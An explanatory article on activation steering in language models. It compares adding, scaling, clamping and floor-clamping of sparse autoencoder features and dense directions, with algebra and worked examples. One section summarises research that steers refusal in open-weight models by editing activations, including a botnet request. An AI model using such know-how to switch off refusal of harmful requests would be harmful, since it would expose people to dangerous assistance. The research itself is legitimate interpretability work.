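# Adding to, Scaling and Clamping a Feature in Activation Steering

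## Features, sparse autoencoders and the four ways to edit a feature

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers inside the model while it runs, without changing its trained weights or the user's prompt. Someone who wants a model to write more about weddings, for example, finds a pattern in those numbers that goes with weddings and strengthens it during each pass through the model. They can add a fixed amount of the pattern, multiply the amount already present, set the amount to a chosen level, or raise it only when it is below a chosen level.

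### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list accumulates the layers' outputs. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and they call its contents for one token at one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token. Some of the experiments in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) use GPT-2-XL, an older model whose activations have 1,600 numbers each.

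The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because earlier layers pass information to all later ones through it, so an edit at layer 10 reaches everything from layer 10 onwards. Information also flows only forward through the text, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) illustrate in *Steering LLMs?* with the word "bar". In "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", the model cannot yet tell the two meanings apart at "bar", because the words that distinguish them come later. A concept can therefore be missing from one token's activation and present in the next one's, so the amount of a concept has to be measured at each token.

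### Features as directions

Editing a single number in the activation, or a single neuron, works badly because neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Most steering work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and an activation can contain more or less of it. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for a concept, together with a value for how strongly it is present on a given token. A second hypothesis, superposition, explains how a model could represent far more concepts than its activations have numbers, because a space with many dimensions has room for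 a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Both remain hypotheses. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, pushing an activation along one feature's direction also pushes it a little along others.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding many features at once is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) published more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each with between about 16,000 and about a million features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the successor, Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

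The arithmetic is short. Take an activation $x$. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a raw score for every feature $i$ by multiplying $x$ with a list of learned weights for that feature and adding a learned constant:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

An activation function then filters the scores. (The name is unfortunate; it has nothing to do with activations in the sense above.) Gemma Scope uses one called JumpReLU, which keeps a score if it exceeds a positive threshold $\theta_i$ and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training sets a separate threshold for each feature:

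$$v_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \qquad v_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The result $v_i$ is the feature's value on this token.

JumpReLU uses a threshold because ReLU, an older function, zeroes only negative scores. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, point out that an irrelevant feature usually gets a low score but not always a negative one. For example, a feature might score 1.4 on an unrelated token and 2.6 on a relevant one. ReLU keeps both. Subtracting 2 from every score before applying ReLU would remove the false positive, but it would also shrink the genuine value from 2.6 to 0.6. JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 sets the false positive to 0 and leaves the genuine value at 2.6.

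The second half of the SAE, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the values:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i v_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction for each unit of the feature's value. In Gemma Scope every decoder direction has length 1, so a feature with a value of 40 contributes a vector of length 40. The SAE detects the feature with a separate vector, the encoder weights $w_i$.

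The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is never perfect, and the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35 percent in the error. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction therefore damages the model even if nobody edits a feature. Lieberum and colleagues found this damage consistently worse in the residual stream than in the outputs of individual sub-layers.

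### Why most values are exactly zero

Sparsity comes from training. A JumpReLU SAE minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of features with } v_i > 0)$$

The first term penalizes squared reconstruction error, and the second adds $\lambda$ for every active feature. Using one more feature lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. Nearly all features fail this condition on nearly all tokens, and the threshold then sets their values to exactly zero.

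Templeton and colleagues got the same pattern using the older ReLU with a penalty on the size of the values. Their SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. Even in the smallest SAE, more than 99.9 percent of the values on a typical token were zero.

Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which made up just 0.13 percent of the tokens in their training data, so a feature that tracks it properly should be off almost all the time. When the feature was active, 81 percent of the tokens were Arabic script. The share was 98 percent where its value exceeded 5, but 25 percent at the faintest values. A high value is thus much better evidence that the concept is present than a barely positive one. Most features are rarely active, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues found some JumpReLU features that were active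 on more than 10 percent of tokens. These made up less than 0.06 percent of the 131,000 features in the SAE.

A feature is silent on a token when its value there is exactly zero. SAE features are silent on most tokens.

### Dense directions

Many steering methods use no SAE. The simplest alternative takes a set of texts that express a concept and a set that do not, averages the model's activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, call this difference-in-means. They rescale the resulting direction to length 1 and measure how much of it an activation contains by taking the dot product,

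$$p = x \cdot d$$

which is the projection of $x$ on $d$.

The projection has no threshold. A dot product over hundreds or thousands of numbers is exactly zero only by coincidence, so practically every token has some projection on the direction, including tokens unrelated to the concept. The projection is negative when the activation points away from the direction. Zero has no special meaning on this scale. If activations generally lean towards $d$, a token unrelated to the concept might have a projection of 12, and one that expresses it might have a projection of 20. For an SAE feature, by contrast, zero means that the SAE doesn't use the feature to reconstruct the token's activation.

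The encoder's value for a feature can disagree with the dot product of the activation and the feature's decoder direction. When the encoder's value is zero, the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, but the activation usually still has some projection on its decoder direction. This happens because other active features have directions that are not quite at right angles to it, and because the reconstruction error can point partly along it. Whether a feature is "present" therefore depends on which number is used, and a paper that multiplies or clamps "the feature" has to specify which one it changes.

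### The four edits

Templeton and colleagues edit an SAE feature as follows. They run the encoder on the activation, change the value of one feature, run the decoder, and add the original reconstruction error back. Jørgensen and Hansen use the same procedure. Keeping the error means that the SAE's imperfections do no harm by themselves, since everything the edit has not touched cancels out. If the feature's value goes from $v$ to $v'$, the new activation is simply

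$$x' = x + (v' - v)\,d$$

All four edits fit this pattern and differ only in the rule for how much of $d$ to add. In the table, $v$ is the current value of the feature. For a dense direction of length 1, the projection $p$ replaces $v$.

| Edit | New activation | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Additive steering | $x' = x + a\,d$ | Add the same multiple of the direction, whatever the feature's current value. |
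| Multiplicative steering (scaling) | $x' = x + (k-1)\,v\,d$ | Multiply the feature's current value by the factor $k$. |
| Clamping | $x' = x + (t-v)\,d$ | Replace the feature's current value with the target $t$. |
| Floor clamping | $x' = x + \max(0,\ t-v)\,d$ | Raise the value to $t$ if it is below $t$, and otherwise leave it alone. |

Suppose a feature's current value is 3. Adding 5 makes it 8, scaling it by 2 makes it 6, and either clamping it to 5 or setting a floor of 5 makes it 5. If the current value is 7, the clamp lowers it to 5, but the floor leaves it at 7. Additive steering is the only one of the four that can work without the current value, so it needs only a direction. Floor clamping is also called minimum clamping or activation capping.

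### Units of strength

The constant $a$, the factor $k$ and the target $t$ are all called steering strength, and papers report them on different scales. A common unit is the feature's largest observed value. This maximum varies widely between features, so a raw strength of 50 might be extreme for one and ordinary for another. Dividing by the maximum makes strengths roughly comparable. Templeton and colleagues clamp in these units, typically between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum on the SAE's training data. The encoder never outputs a negative value, but a user can set one, and the edit then subtracts the feature's direction. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

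Wu and colleagues also multiply a steering factor by the feature's maximum activation. This maximum depends on which texts are searched, so they tried values from the public feature database Neuronpedia and from their own evaluation data. Steering performance hardly changed. Jørgensen and Hansen instead give raw values, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25. Turner and colleagues report coefficients, usually below 15, that multiply the unnormalized difference between two activations. A "strength of 10" can therefore mean very different things in different papers. The factor $k$ in multiplicative steering differs from all of these because it is a pure number whose effect depends on the value it multiplies.

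### Where the forms came from

Additive steering came first. Wu and colleagues trace the difference-in-means technique to work on image generators in 2016. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Subramani, Suresh and Peters used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make a small GPT-2 model produce a particular sentence when added to its activations. Vectors added in the middle layers recovered the target sentences almost perfectly. They also shifted the sentiment of restaurant reviews by adding multiples of a difference between averages, and found that large multiples often made the text repeat itself.

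Turner and colleagues made a steering vector without searching for one. They ran the model on two short contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the result to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, over 90 percent of GPT-2-XL's continuations mentioned weddings or related words, compared with about 2 percent without the vector.

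Clamping came into use with SAEs. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, prompted a one-layer model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and clamped the Arabic script feature at its maximum observed value, to check that the feature influenced the output in the way its label suggested. They also set features to zero to see which predictions got worse. The following year, Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token in a production model, most famously a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers who steer with SAEs commonly add a decoder direction instead, as Wu and colleagues observe, whereas most of Anthropic's work uses clamping. Wu and colleagues tried floor clamping as a new variant in 2025.

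This history gives little guidance to a user who wants more of some concept in a model's answers, because papers often choose one form of edit at the outset and report results for that form. In *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for features in Gemma 2 9B and tested how well each feature steered by adding its decoder direction. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features in the same model, using SAEs from the same Gemma Scope collection. When a feature steers poorly in such a study, it may be a bad feature or a good one that needed a different edit. Finding out which requires an experiment that applies more than one form of edit to the same feature, with a fair choice of strength for each.

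## What the algebra says about adding, scaling and clamping

The four edits differ only in $\Delta$, the multiple of the direction $d$ that they add to the activation. The table lists $\Delta$ and the resulting feature value for each edit, where $v$ is the feature's current value.

| Edit | Amount $\Delta$ | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adding $a$ | $a$ | $v + a$ |
| Scaling by $k$ | $(k-1)\,v$ | $k\,v$ |
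| Clamping to $t$ | $t - v$ | $t$ |
| Floor clamping at $t$ | $\max(0,\ t - v)$ | $\max(v,\ t)$ |

The last column also shows how each operation affects differences between tokens. If two tokens' values differ by 1, they still differ by 1 after addition, differ by $k$ after scaling, and are equal after clamping. Floor clamping makes the values equal if both started below $t$ and preserves their difference if both started above it.

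### Why the reconstruction error cancels

The clamping formula follows from writing the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error:

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i v_i\,d_i + e$$

Clamping feature $j$ to the target $t$ replaces $v_j$ with $t$ and changes nothing else:

$$x' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,d_i + t\,d_j + e$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $b_{\text{dec}}$, all the other features and the error:

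$$x' - x = (t - v_j)\,d_j$$

This works only if the error $e$ is computed from the unedited reconstruction, as in Wu and colleagues' clamping formula. Leaving the error out would also subtract $e$ from the activation, and recomputing it after the edit would give back the original $x$, because the new error would cancel the whole change.

The result also saves computation. Because the other features cancel, the edit requires computing only $v_j$, which takes one dot product and a comparison with the threshold in an SAE like those of Gemma Scope. Wu and colleagues note that this shortcut doesn't work for TopK SAEs. These keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each token, so one feature's value depends on all the other scores.

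Wu and colleagues abbreviate their formula by omitting the encoder's constant and activation function, but an implementation must include both. If an inactive feature has a raw score of −3, its value is 0, so clamping it to 5 should add 5 units of the direction. Code that followed the abbreviated formula exactly would add 8, because it would subtract the raw score instead of the feature's value.

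Clamping a feature to 5 also does not guarantee that the SAE would return 5 if someone ran it again on the edited activation. The encoder detects the feature with the weights $w_j$, but the edit adds the decoder direction $d_j$, so the new raw score is

$$z_j' = z_j + (t - v_j)\,(w_j \cdot d_j)$$

If $w_j \cdot d_j$ is 0.6, the silent feature in the example goes from −3 to 0 and would still be silent in the SAE. Dense directions of length 1 don't have this problem because the same vector is used for both measuring and editing, so the projection after a clamp is exactly $t$.

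### Three tokens

Suppose a feature has the values 0, 2 and 8 on three tokens. The table gives its value after each edit, with the amount added in brackets.

| Edit | Starting at 0 | Starting at 2 | Starting at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | 5 (+5) | 7 (+5) | 13 (+5) |
| Scale by 3 | 0 (0) | 6 (+4) | 24 (+16) |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 (+5) | 5 (+3) | 5 (−3) |
| Floor at 5 | 5 (+5) | 5 (+3) | 8 (0) |

Scaling has no effect on the token where the feature is inactive and makes its largest change where the feature was already strong. It increases a value $v$ by $(k-1)v$, so scaling by 3 increases the value more than adding 5 does only when $v$ is above 2.5. Clamping adds the most where the feature was weakest.

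On the silent token, where the feature's activation is 0, adding 5, clamping to 5 and setting a floor of 5 are the same edit. This matters in practice because SAE features are silent on most tokens. If the goal is to make a model bring up a concept that is absent from the text, the three forms should do nearly the same thing at the same strength, at least at first.

The three edits could still have different effects over a long answer. Once an edit has made the model write about the concept, the feature will probably become active on the new tokens even without the edit. Addition then puts its 5 units on top of the natural value, while a clamp holds the total at 5 and a floor adds only what is needed to reach 5. If an experiment finds a difference between adding and clamping for a concept that was absent at first, the difference may therefore come from later in the answer or from the strengths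 the experimenters tried. For a dense direction, the three edits are identical only where the projection is exactly zero, which almost never happens.

### When clamping weakens a feature

In the table, the clamp lowers the feature's value on the third token from 8 to 5. So a user who clamps a feature to get more of a concept can get less of it where it was strongest.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition for this reason. Duan tried to predict, before any steering, which SAE features would steer cleanly, using 300 features from each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan collected passages where it was highly active, passages where it was weak or silent, and random passages, then added 1.0 times the decoder direction at the last token. Clamping to 1.0 would have pushed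 the feature up where it was silent and down where its value exceeded 1. Duan calls these reversals "clamp-style sign flips".

Clamping would have spoiled one of the study's main measurements. Duan recorded how each edit changed the model's scores for all possible next tokens, then computed the cosine between the change in each passage and the average change. A cosine of 1 means the two changes point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. For a small edit, the change in the scores is roughly proportional to $\Delta$. Suppose that one unit of the direction has the same effect in three passages where the feature's values are 0, 2 and 8. Adding 5 gives a cosine of 1 in every passage. Clamping to 5 adds 5, 3 and −3 units, so the cosines are 1, 1 and −1. Their average falls to a third, which would make the feature's effect look inconsistent even though each unit of the direction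 had the same effect in all three passages.

This is a good reason to avoid clamping in that experiment, but it is not evidence that clamped features steer worse. Duan's results also show that adding a constant amount does not guarantee a constant effect. In the final test on fresh passages, the average absolute cosine was between 0.80 and 0.88 for the groups of features from Pythia-70M, but only about 0.2 for those from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. So in the two larger models, the same addition changed the output quite differently from one passage to the next.

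Sign flips also depend on the target. If $t$ is at least as high as the feature's largest value, $t - v$ is never negative, and clamping and floor clamping are the same edit. Wu and colleagues tested clamping with fourteen targets, from 0.4 to 100 times the feature's recorded maximum, and only those at 0.4 and 0.8 times were below the maximum. At the other twelve, floor clamping could differ from clamping only on tokens where the feature exceeded its recorded maximum, so their finding of no significant benefit from a floor is unsurprising.

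Clamping is also closer to addition when the target is high. Let $m$ be the feature's maximum. Clamping to $10m$, the top of the range that Templeton and colleagues typically used, adds between $9m$ and $10m$ depending on the token, which differs from adding $10m$ by at most a tenth. Clamping to $0.5m$ adds anything from $-0.5m$ to $0.5m$, whereas addition would add $0.5m$ at every token. A result about clamping at ten times the maximum is therefore weak evidence about clamping within the feature's normal range.

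### Fixing the final level

After addition, a feature's final level still depends on its starting level, whereas clamping sets it to a fixed value. Which is better depends on the purpose. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, call a steering method standardized if its strength setting determines how far the model shows a behaviour, whatever the prompt. They also require that a strength of 1 produce the behaviour and a strength of 0 its absence.

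Their example is refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. One prompt asks for a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and another asks for advice on changing careers. With addition at strength 0, which is no edit, the model refuses to build the botnet and gives the career advice. At strength 1 it refuses both. Addition is non-standardized by their definition because strength 0 gives a different behaviour for each prompt. They say a non-standardized method is fine, and may even be preferable, if the aim is only to make refusal more likely. Standardization matters when someone wants to fully determine the behaviour.

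Clamping a dense direction requires choosing a value to clamp it to. Many methods treat a projection of zero as the absence of the behaviour. Marshall and colleagues argue that this is unjustified, because typical activations often lie far from zero and most behaviours are typically present to some degree. They describe the amount of a behaviour as an affine function of the activation, a linear function plus a constant, where the constant determines which activation counts as zero.

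They estimate this reference level from examples. Let $\mu^-$ and $\mu^+$ be the average activations over prompts without and with the behaviour, and $r = \mu^+ - \mu^-$ the difference-in-means vector, with $d$ and $p$ as before. Writing $p^-$ and $p^+$ for the projections of the two averages, their edit, which they call affine concept editing, is

$$x' = x - p\,d + p^-\,d + \alpha\,r$$

The term $-p\,d$ removes the activation's current component along the direction. The term $p^-\,d$ puts back the level that is typical when the behaviour is absent, and $\alpha\,r$ adds the desired amount of the behaviour. Since $r$ has length $p^+ - p^-$, the whole edit amounts to clamping the projection to

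$$t = p^- + \alpha\,(p^+ - p^-)$$

Affine concept editing is a clamp whose scale comes from data, because its target is the average level without the behaviour at $\alpha = 0$ and the average level with it at $\alpha = 1$.

To see why the reference level matters, suppose the averages are 12 without the behaviour and 20 with it, and two prompts start at 9 and 15.

| Edit | Starting at 9 | Starting at 15 |
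|---|---|---|
| Add $r$ | 17 | 23 |
| Remove the component | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the component, then add $r$ | 8 | 8 |
| Affine edit, $\alpha = 0$ | 12 | 12 |
| Affine edit, $\alpha = 1$ | 20 | 20 |

Marshall and colleagues discuss an earlier method that removes the component and adds $r$. This method brings both prompts to the same level, 8, but that is lower than the average for prompts without the behaviour, even though adding $r$ was meant to produce the behaviour.

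To test the method, Marshall and colleagues steered refusal in ten open-weight models. They edited every token at one layer near the middle of each model, took harmful and harmless prompts from two public datasets, and had Llama 3 70B Instruct judge whether each answer was a refusal. A perfectly standardized method would produce the same refusal rate for harmful and harmless prompts at every steering strength. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the two rates were much closer with the affine edit than with addition. The affine edit also had more uniform effects in the other models, including some in which no method fully controlled refusal.

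The uniformity was imperfect. The curves for Llama 3 8B Instruct nearly met at strengths of −0.5 and 1.5, rather than at the 0 and 1 that the derivation predicts. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their direction may be flawed, or that removing one component does not erase all the information about refusal. A more sophisticated erasure technique did not help, and in many cases made things worse. The formula gives reason to expect some dependence on the prompt, because a clamp fixes only the component along $d$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If the model also represents the harmfulness of a request in other directions, later layers can still use that information. The experiments covered only refusal, so they don't show how much more uniform other behaviours would become.

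SAE features have a natural reference level at zero, but clamping one does not fix the activation's projection on the feature's decoder direction. Clamping the feature from $v$ to $t$ changes the projection from $p$ to $p + t - v$. For example, if one token has $v = 0$ and $p = 3$ and another has $v = 2$ and $p = 4$, clamping the feature to 5 gives projections of 8 and 7. The difference comes from the other features and the reconstruction error. If later layers respond to the projection and not to the SAE's value, clamping an SAE feature standardizes less than it appears to.

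### Clamping a direction that was trained for steering

So far the direction has been given in advance, either by an SAE or by a difference between averages. It is also possible to train a direction by gradient descent so that the edited model writes about a chosen concept. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train a vector $r$ together with the factor $\alpha$ that multiplies it. Their additive edit is $x' = x + \alpha\,r$. For clamping they first remove the existing component:

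$$x' = x + \alpha\,r - p\,d$$

With $d$ again being $r$ rescaled to length 1, this sets the projection to $\alpha$ times the length of $r$.

To work out how to choose learning rates and starting values for $\alpha$ and $r$, Bao and colleagues analysed what happens as the model's width $n$, the number of entries in an activation, goes to infinity. They required that the edit's change to each entry neither explode nor shrink to nothing as $n$ grows, and that training keep updating both $\alpha$ and $r$ by useful amounts. For addition, this means that the product of the two learning rates should stay constant as $n$ grows. The starting values should not grow faster with $n$ than the corresponding learning rates. In practice, they make the learning rate for the direction $r$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the one for the factor $\alpha$ proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so a model four times as wide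 gets half the learning rate for $r$ and twice the learning rate for $\alpha$.

The same analysis for clamping gives the same conditions. The only difference arises when the settings are badly chosen. If $\alpha\,r$ is far too small, an additive edit hardly changes the activation, but a clamp still removes the existing component, so after the start of training its effect can't shrink to zero.

Bao and colleagues consider this extra stability to be of limited practical use. They found no essential difference between the two forms in their experiments, and they recommend addition because it is simpler and takes less computation. With everything possible computed in advance, clamping takes about $4n$ operations per token and addition takes $n$. This difference is a weak reason to prefer addition, because by their own estimate for Llama 2 7B both come to less than 0.0002 percent of the model's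 normal computation.

The similarity may also be specific to trained vectors. Training can adapt the direction and the factor to whichever edit is used, so a vector trained for clamping can compensate for what the clamp removes. An SAE's decoder direction is trained to reconstruct activations, so it isn't adapted to either edit.

### What normalization does to a large edit

The formulas above describe the activation at the moment of the edit. Later layers do not read it in that form. Before each attention or feed-forward step, the model normalizes a copy of the residual stream, and the step works on the copy. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), modern models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen use a version called RMSNorm. It divides the activation by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned number:

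$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the activation, $g$ contains the learned numbers, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Without the factor $g$, every normalized activation would have the same length. If an edit makes one direction take up more of that length, less remains for the other directions.

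The size of the effect is easy to work out when $d$ is at right angles to $x$. Adding $\Delta\,d$ changes the length from $\lVert x \rVert$ to $\sqrt{\lVert x \rVert^2 + \Delta^2}$, so after normalization the original content has shrunk by the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \Delta^2 / \lVert x \rVert^2}}$$

For an activation of length 100, adding 50 units leaves the original content at 89 percent of its previous size, adding 100 leaves 71 percent, and adding 1,000 leaves 10 percent. Later steps receive a smaller version of the rest of the activation, even though the edit subtracts nothing from it. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives a factor of the same form for video-generation models in which one entry of the activation is extremely large. Amplifying that entry suppresses all the others, and erasing it removes that suppression.

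Large edits also have diminishing returns. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the derivative of RMSNorm, which describes how its output responds to a small further change in the activation. RMSNorm removes the part of the change that points along the activation and divides the rest by the activation's root mean square. After a very large addition, the activation points almost entirely along $d$, so adding more of $d$ has almost no effect. RMSNorm also shrinks the differences between prompts, because it divides them by a large number.

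In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) consider a transformer in which someone adds $\alpha$ times a steering vector to the residual stream at every position. They prove that as $\alpha$ grows, the model's scores for the next token approach values that depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. This happens because each later step receives a normalized input, so its output stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes, while the added vector keeps growing and eventually dominates the sum.

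Their experiments on eleven language models are consistent with this. They measured cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text, on a million tokens. It rose as the strength $\alpha$ moved away from zero in either direction, at first roughly in proportion to $\alpha^2$, and then levelled off, as expected once the prompt no longer affects the predictions. As the strength increased, most tokens related to the concept became more likely and then less likely again, while a few came to dominate. With a vector for joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", regardless of the context. Templeton and colleagues observed that extreme clamping made Claude 3 Sonnet repeat one token endlessly, which looks like the same phenomenon.

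The theorem is about addition, but clamping has the same limit, because $t - v$ is nearly equal to $t$ when the target $t$ is very large. Scaling approaches that limit only on tokens where the feature is already active. The choice between adding and clamping therefore matters mostly at moderate strengths, where the model can still follow the prompt.

Normalization also limits how well clamping, like addition, can standardize a feature's strength across tokens. Suppose that two tokens' activations have lengths of 100 and 400, and that clamping adds 100 units of a previously absent direction at right angles to each. The added component is 71 percent as long as the first edited activation and 24 percent as long as the second. Although the clamp sets the same value on both tokens, the feature is about three times as strong on the first as on the second after normalization.

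Normalization can also weaken the steering vector. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 improved performance less than vectors for neighbouring layers. Inserting the layer 24 vector just after the normalization at the start of layer 25, instead of before it, closed the gap. One possible reason is that the learned numbers $g$ can shrink the entries on which a particular vector's effect depends. If so, the same strength would have less effect at some layers than at others, whichever form the edit takes.

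## Why scaling does nothing to a silent feature

Scaling adds $(k-1)\,v\,d$ to the activation, where $v$ is the feature's current value. On a token where the feature is silent, $v$ is exactly zero, so the edit adds nothing:

$$x' = x + (k-1)\cdot 0\cdot d = x$$

A silent feature has an activation of zero, so multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero. Scaling therefore can't introduce a concept on a token where the SAE does not already detect it. Adding and clamping can, because the constant $a$ and the target $t$ do not depend on the current activation.

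Scaling a feature also leaves a whole answer unchanged if the feature stays silent throughout. Suppose someone scales a wedding feature while a model answers a question about tax law, and the edit keeps the reconstruction error. If the feature is silent on every token of the question, the model's activations are the same as without steering, and so are its probabilities for the first token of the answer. If the feature is silent on that token too, the probabilities for the second token are also unchanged, and so on. Given the same random choices, the steered answer matches the unsteered one word for word until the feature first fires.

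### The jump at the threshold

JumpReLU makes the boundary between silent and active abrupt. Take a feature with a threshold of 2 and two tokens with nearly the same raw score:

| Raw score | Value | After scaling by 10 | After adding 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 21 | 7.1 |

With a JumpReLU threshold between 1.9 and 2.1, scaling by 10 turns raw scores of 1.9 and 2.1 into 0 and 21. After addition, the two values differ by only 2.1. With ReLU, scaling by 10 would give 19 and 21. So if a JumpReLU feature's raw score stays near the threshold, scaling can give one token no push and the next a large one. A larger factor widens this gap, but the token at 1.9 still gets no push. JumpReLU is still in use, for example in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains SAEs for Qwen3 models.

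Multiplying the raw score before it reaches the threshold is a different edit, because it can switch on a silent feature. With a factor of 10, a raw score of 1.9 becomes 19, which passes the threshold, so the feature switches on. A raw score of −1 becomes −10, and the feature stays silent. Papers don't always make clear which edit they mean. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) describes multiplying a refusal feature's "pre-activation", another name for the raw score, in the model Phi-3 Mini. The paper uses a TopK SAE, which keeps the 32 highest scores on each token. If the multiplication came before this selection, a large factor could lift a silent feature into the top 32 and push another feature out. If it came afterwards, a silent feature stayed silent.

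Which tokens a feature is silent on also depends on how the SAE was trained. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), thresholds rose with the number of active features per token in JumpReLU SAEs and fell in BatchTopK SAEs. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the learned thresholds for Gemma 2 2B seem to increase from earlier to later layers. A threshold is only meaningful relative to the raw scores, so a higher one doesn't necessarily mean that features are silent more often. But the feature for a concept can be active on a token in one SAE and silent in another SAE for the same layer, and then scaling it only has an effect with the first.

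### How rarely features fire

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features, of which an average of 20 are active on each token. The average feature therefore fires on 0.12 percent of tokens, or about once in 820 tokens. In a 128-token answer, it is expected to fire 0.16 times. The SAE that O'Brien and colleagues used has almost the same rate, with 32 of 24,576 features active per token.

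Individual features vary a lot around such averages. For three types of SAE with 32 active features per token, *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) gives median firing rates of 0.24, 0.43 and 1.10 percent, or 0.3 to 1.4 tokens in a 128-token answer. *ContextBench* (2025), which includes features from Gemma Scope, classes features that fire on fewer than 0.1 percent of tokens as low-density and those that fire on more than 0.5 percent as high-density. Some features hardly ever fire. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, treats it as satisfactory if about 10 percent of features do not fire once in 100,000 tokens.

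Some features do fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes 21 features in a model's final layer that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens and promote or suppress words beginning with a particular letter. Scaling these features would often have an effect because there would be a nonzero activation to multiply, but few people want to steer a model by the first letter of its words.

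Firings also cluster in relevant text, which makes the averages misleading. If firings were independent, a feature with a rate of 0.12 percent would be silent in about 86 percent of 128-token answers. If it instead fired on 40 tokens of every answer in which it fired at all, the same average rate would leave it silent in 255 answers out of 256. Scaling would then have a large effect on one answer in 256 and no effect on the others.

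One real feature in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) fired at more than 50 positions in one text and at none in another. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that SAE features persist over longer stretches of text in deeper layers, so scaling in a later layer may affect longer runs of tokens. But according to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), features for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions across a text. So scaling a wedding feature may affect only some of the tokens, even in an answer about weddings.

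SAEs can also be trained so that their features fire more smoothly. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joins a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. Different features switch on and off at the boundaries and change little from token to token in between. Scaling such a feature would probably give a steadier push within a relevant passage, but it would still do nothing where the feature is off.

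### How scaling could take hold later in an answer

A feature that is silent at the start of an answer may fire later, and scaling then has a nonzero value to multiply. When a model is steered at a single layer, earlier edits can change the feature's later values only by changing which words the model writes. An edit at layer 10, for example, changes what the later layers compute, but the feature's value on the next token comes from the layer 10 activation before that token is edited. That activation is computed from the words so far, in steps that earlier edits don't affect.

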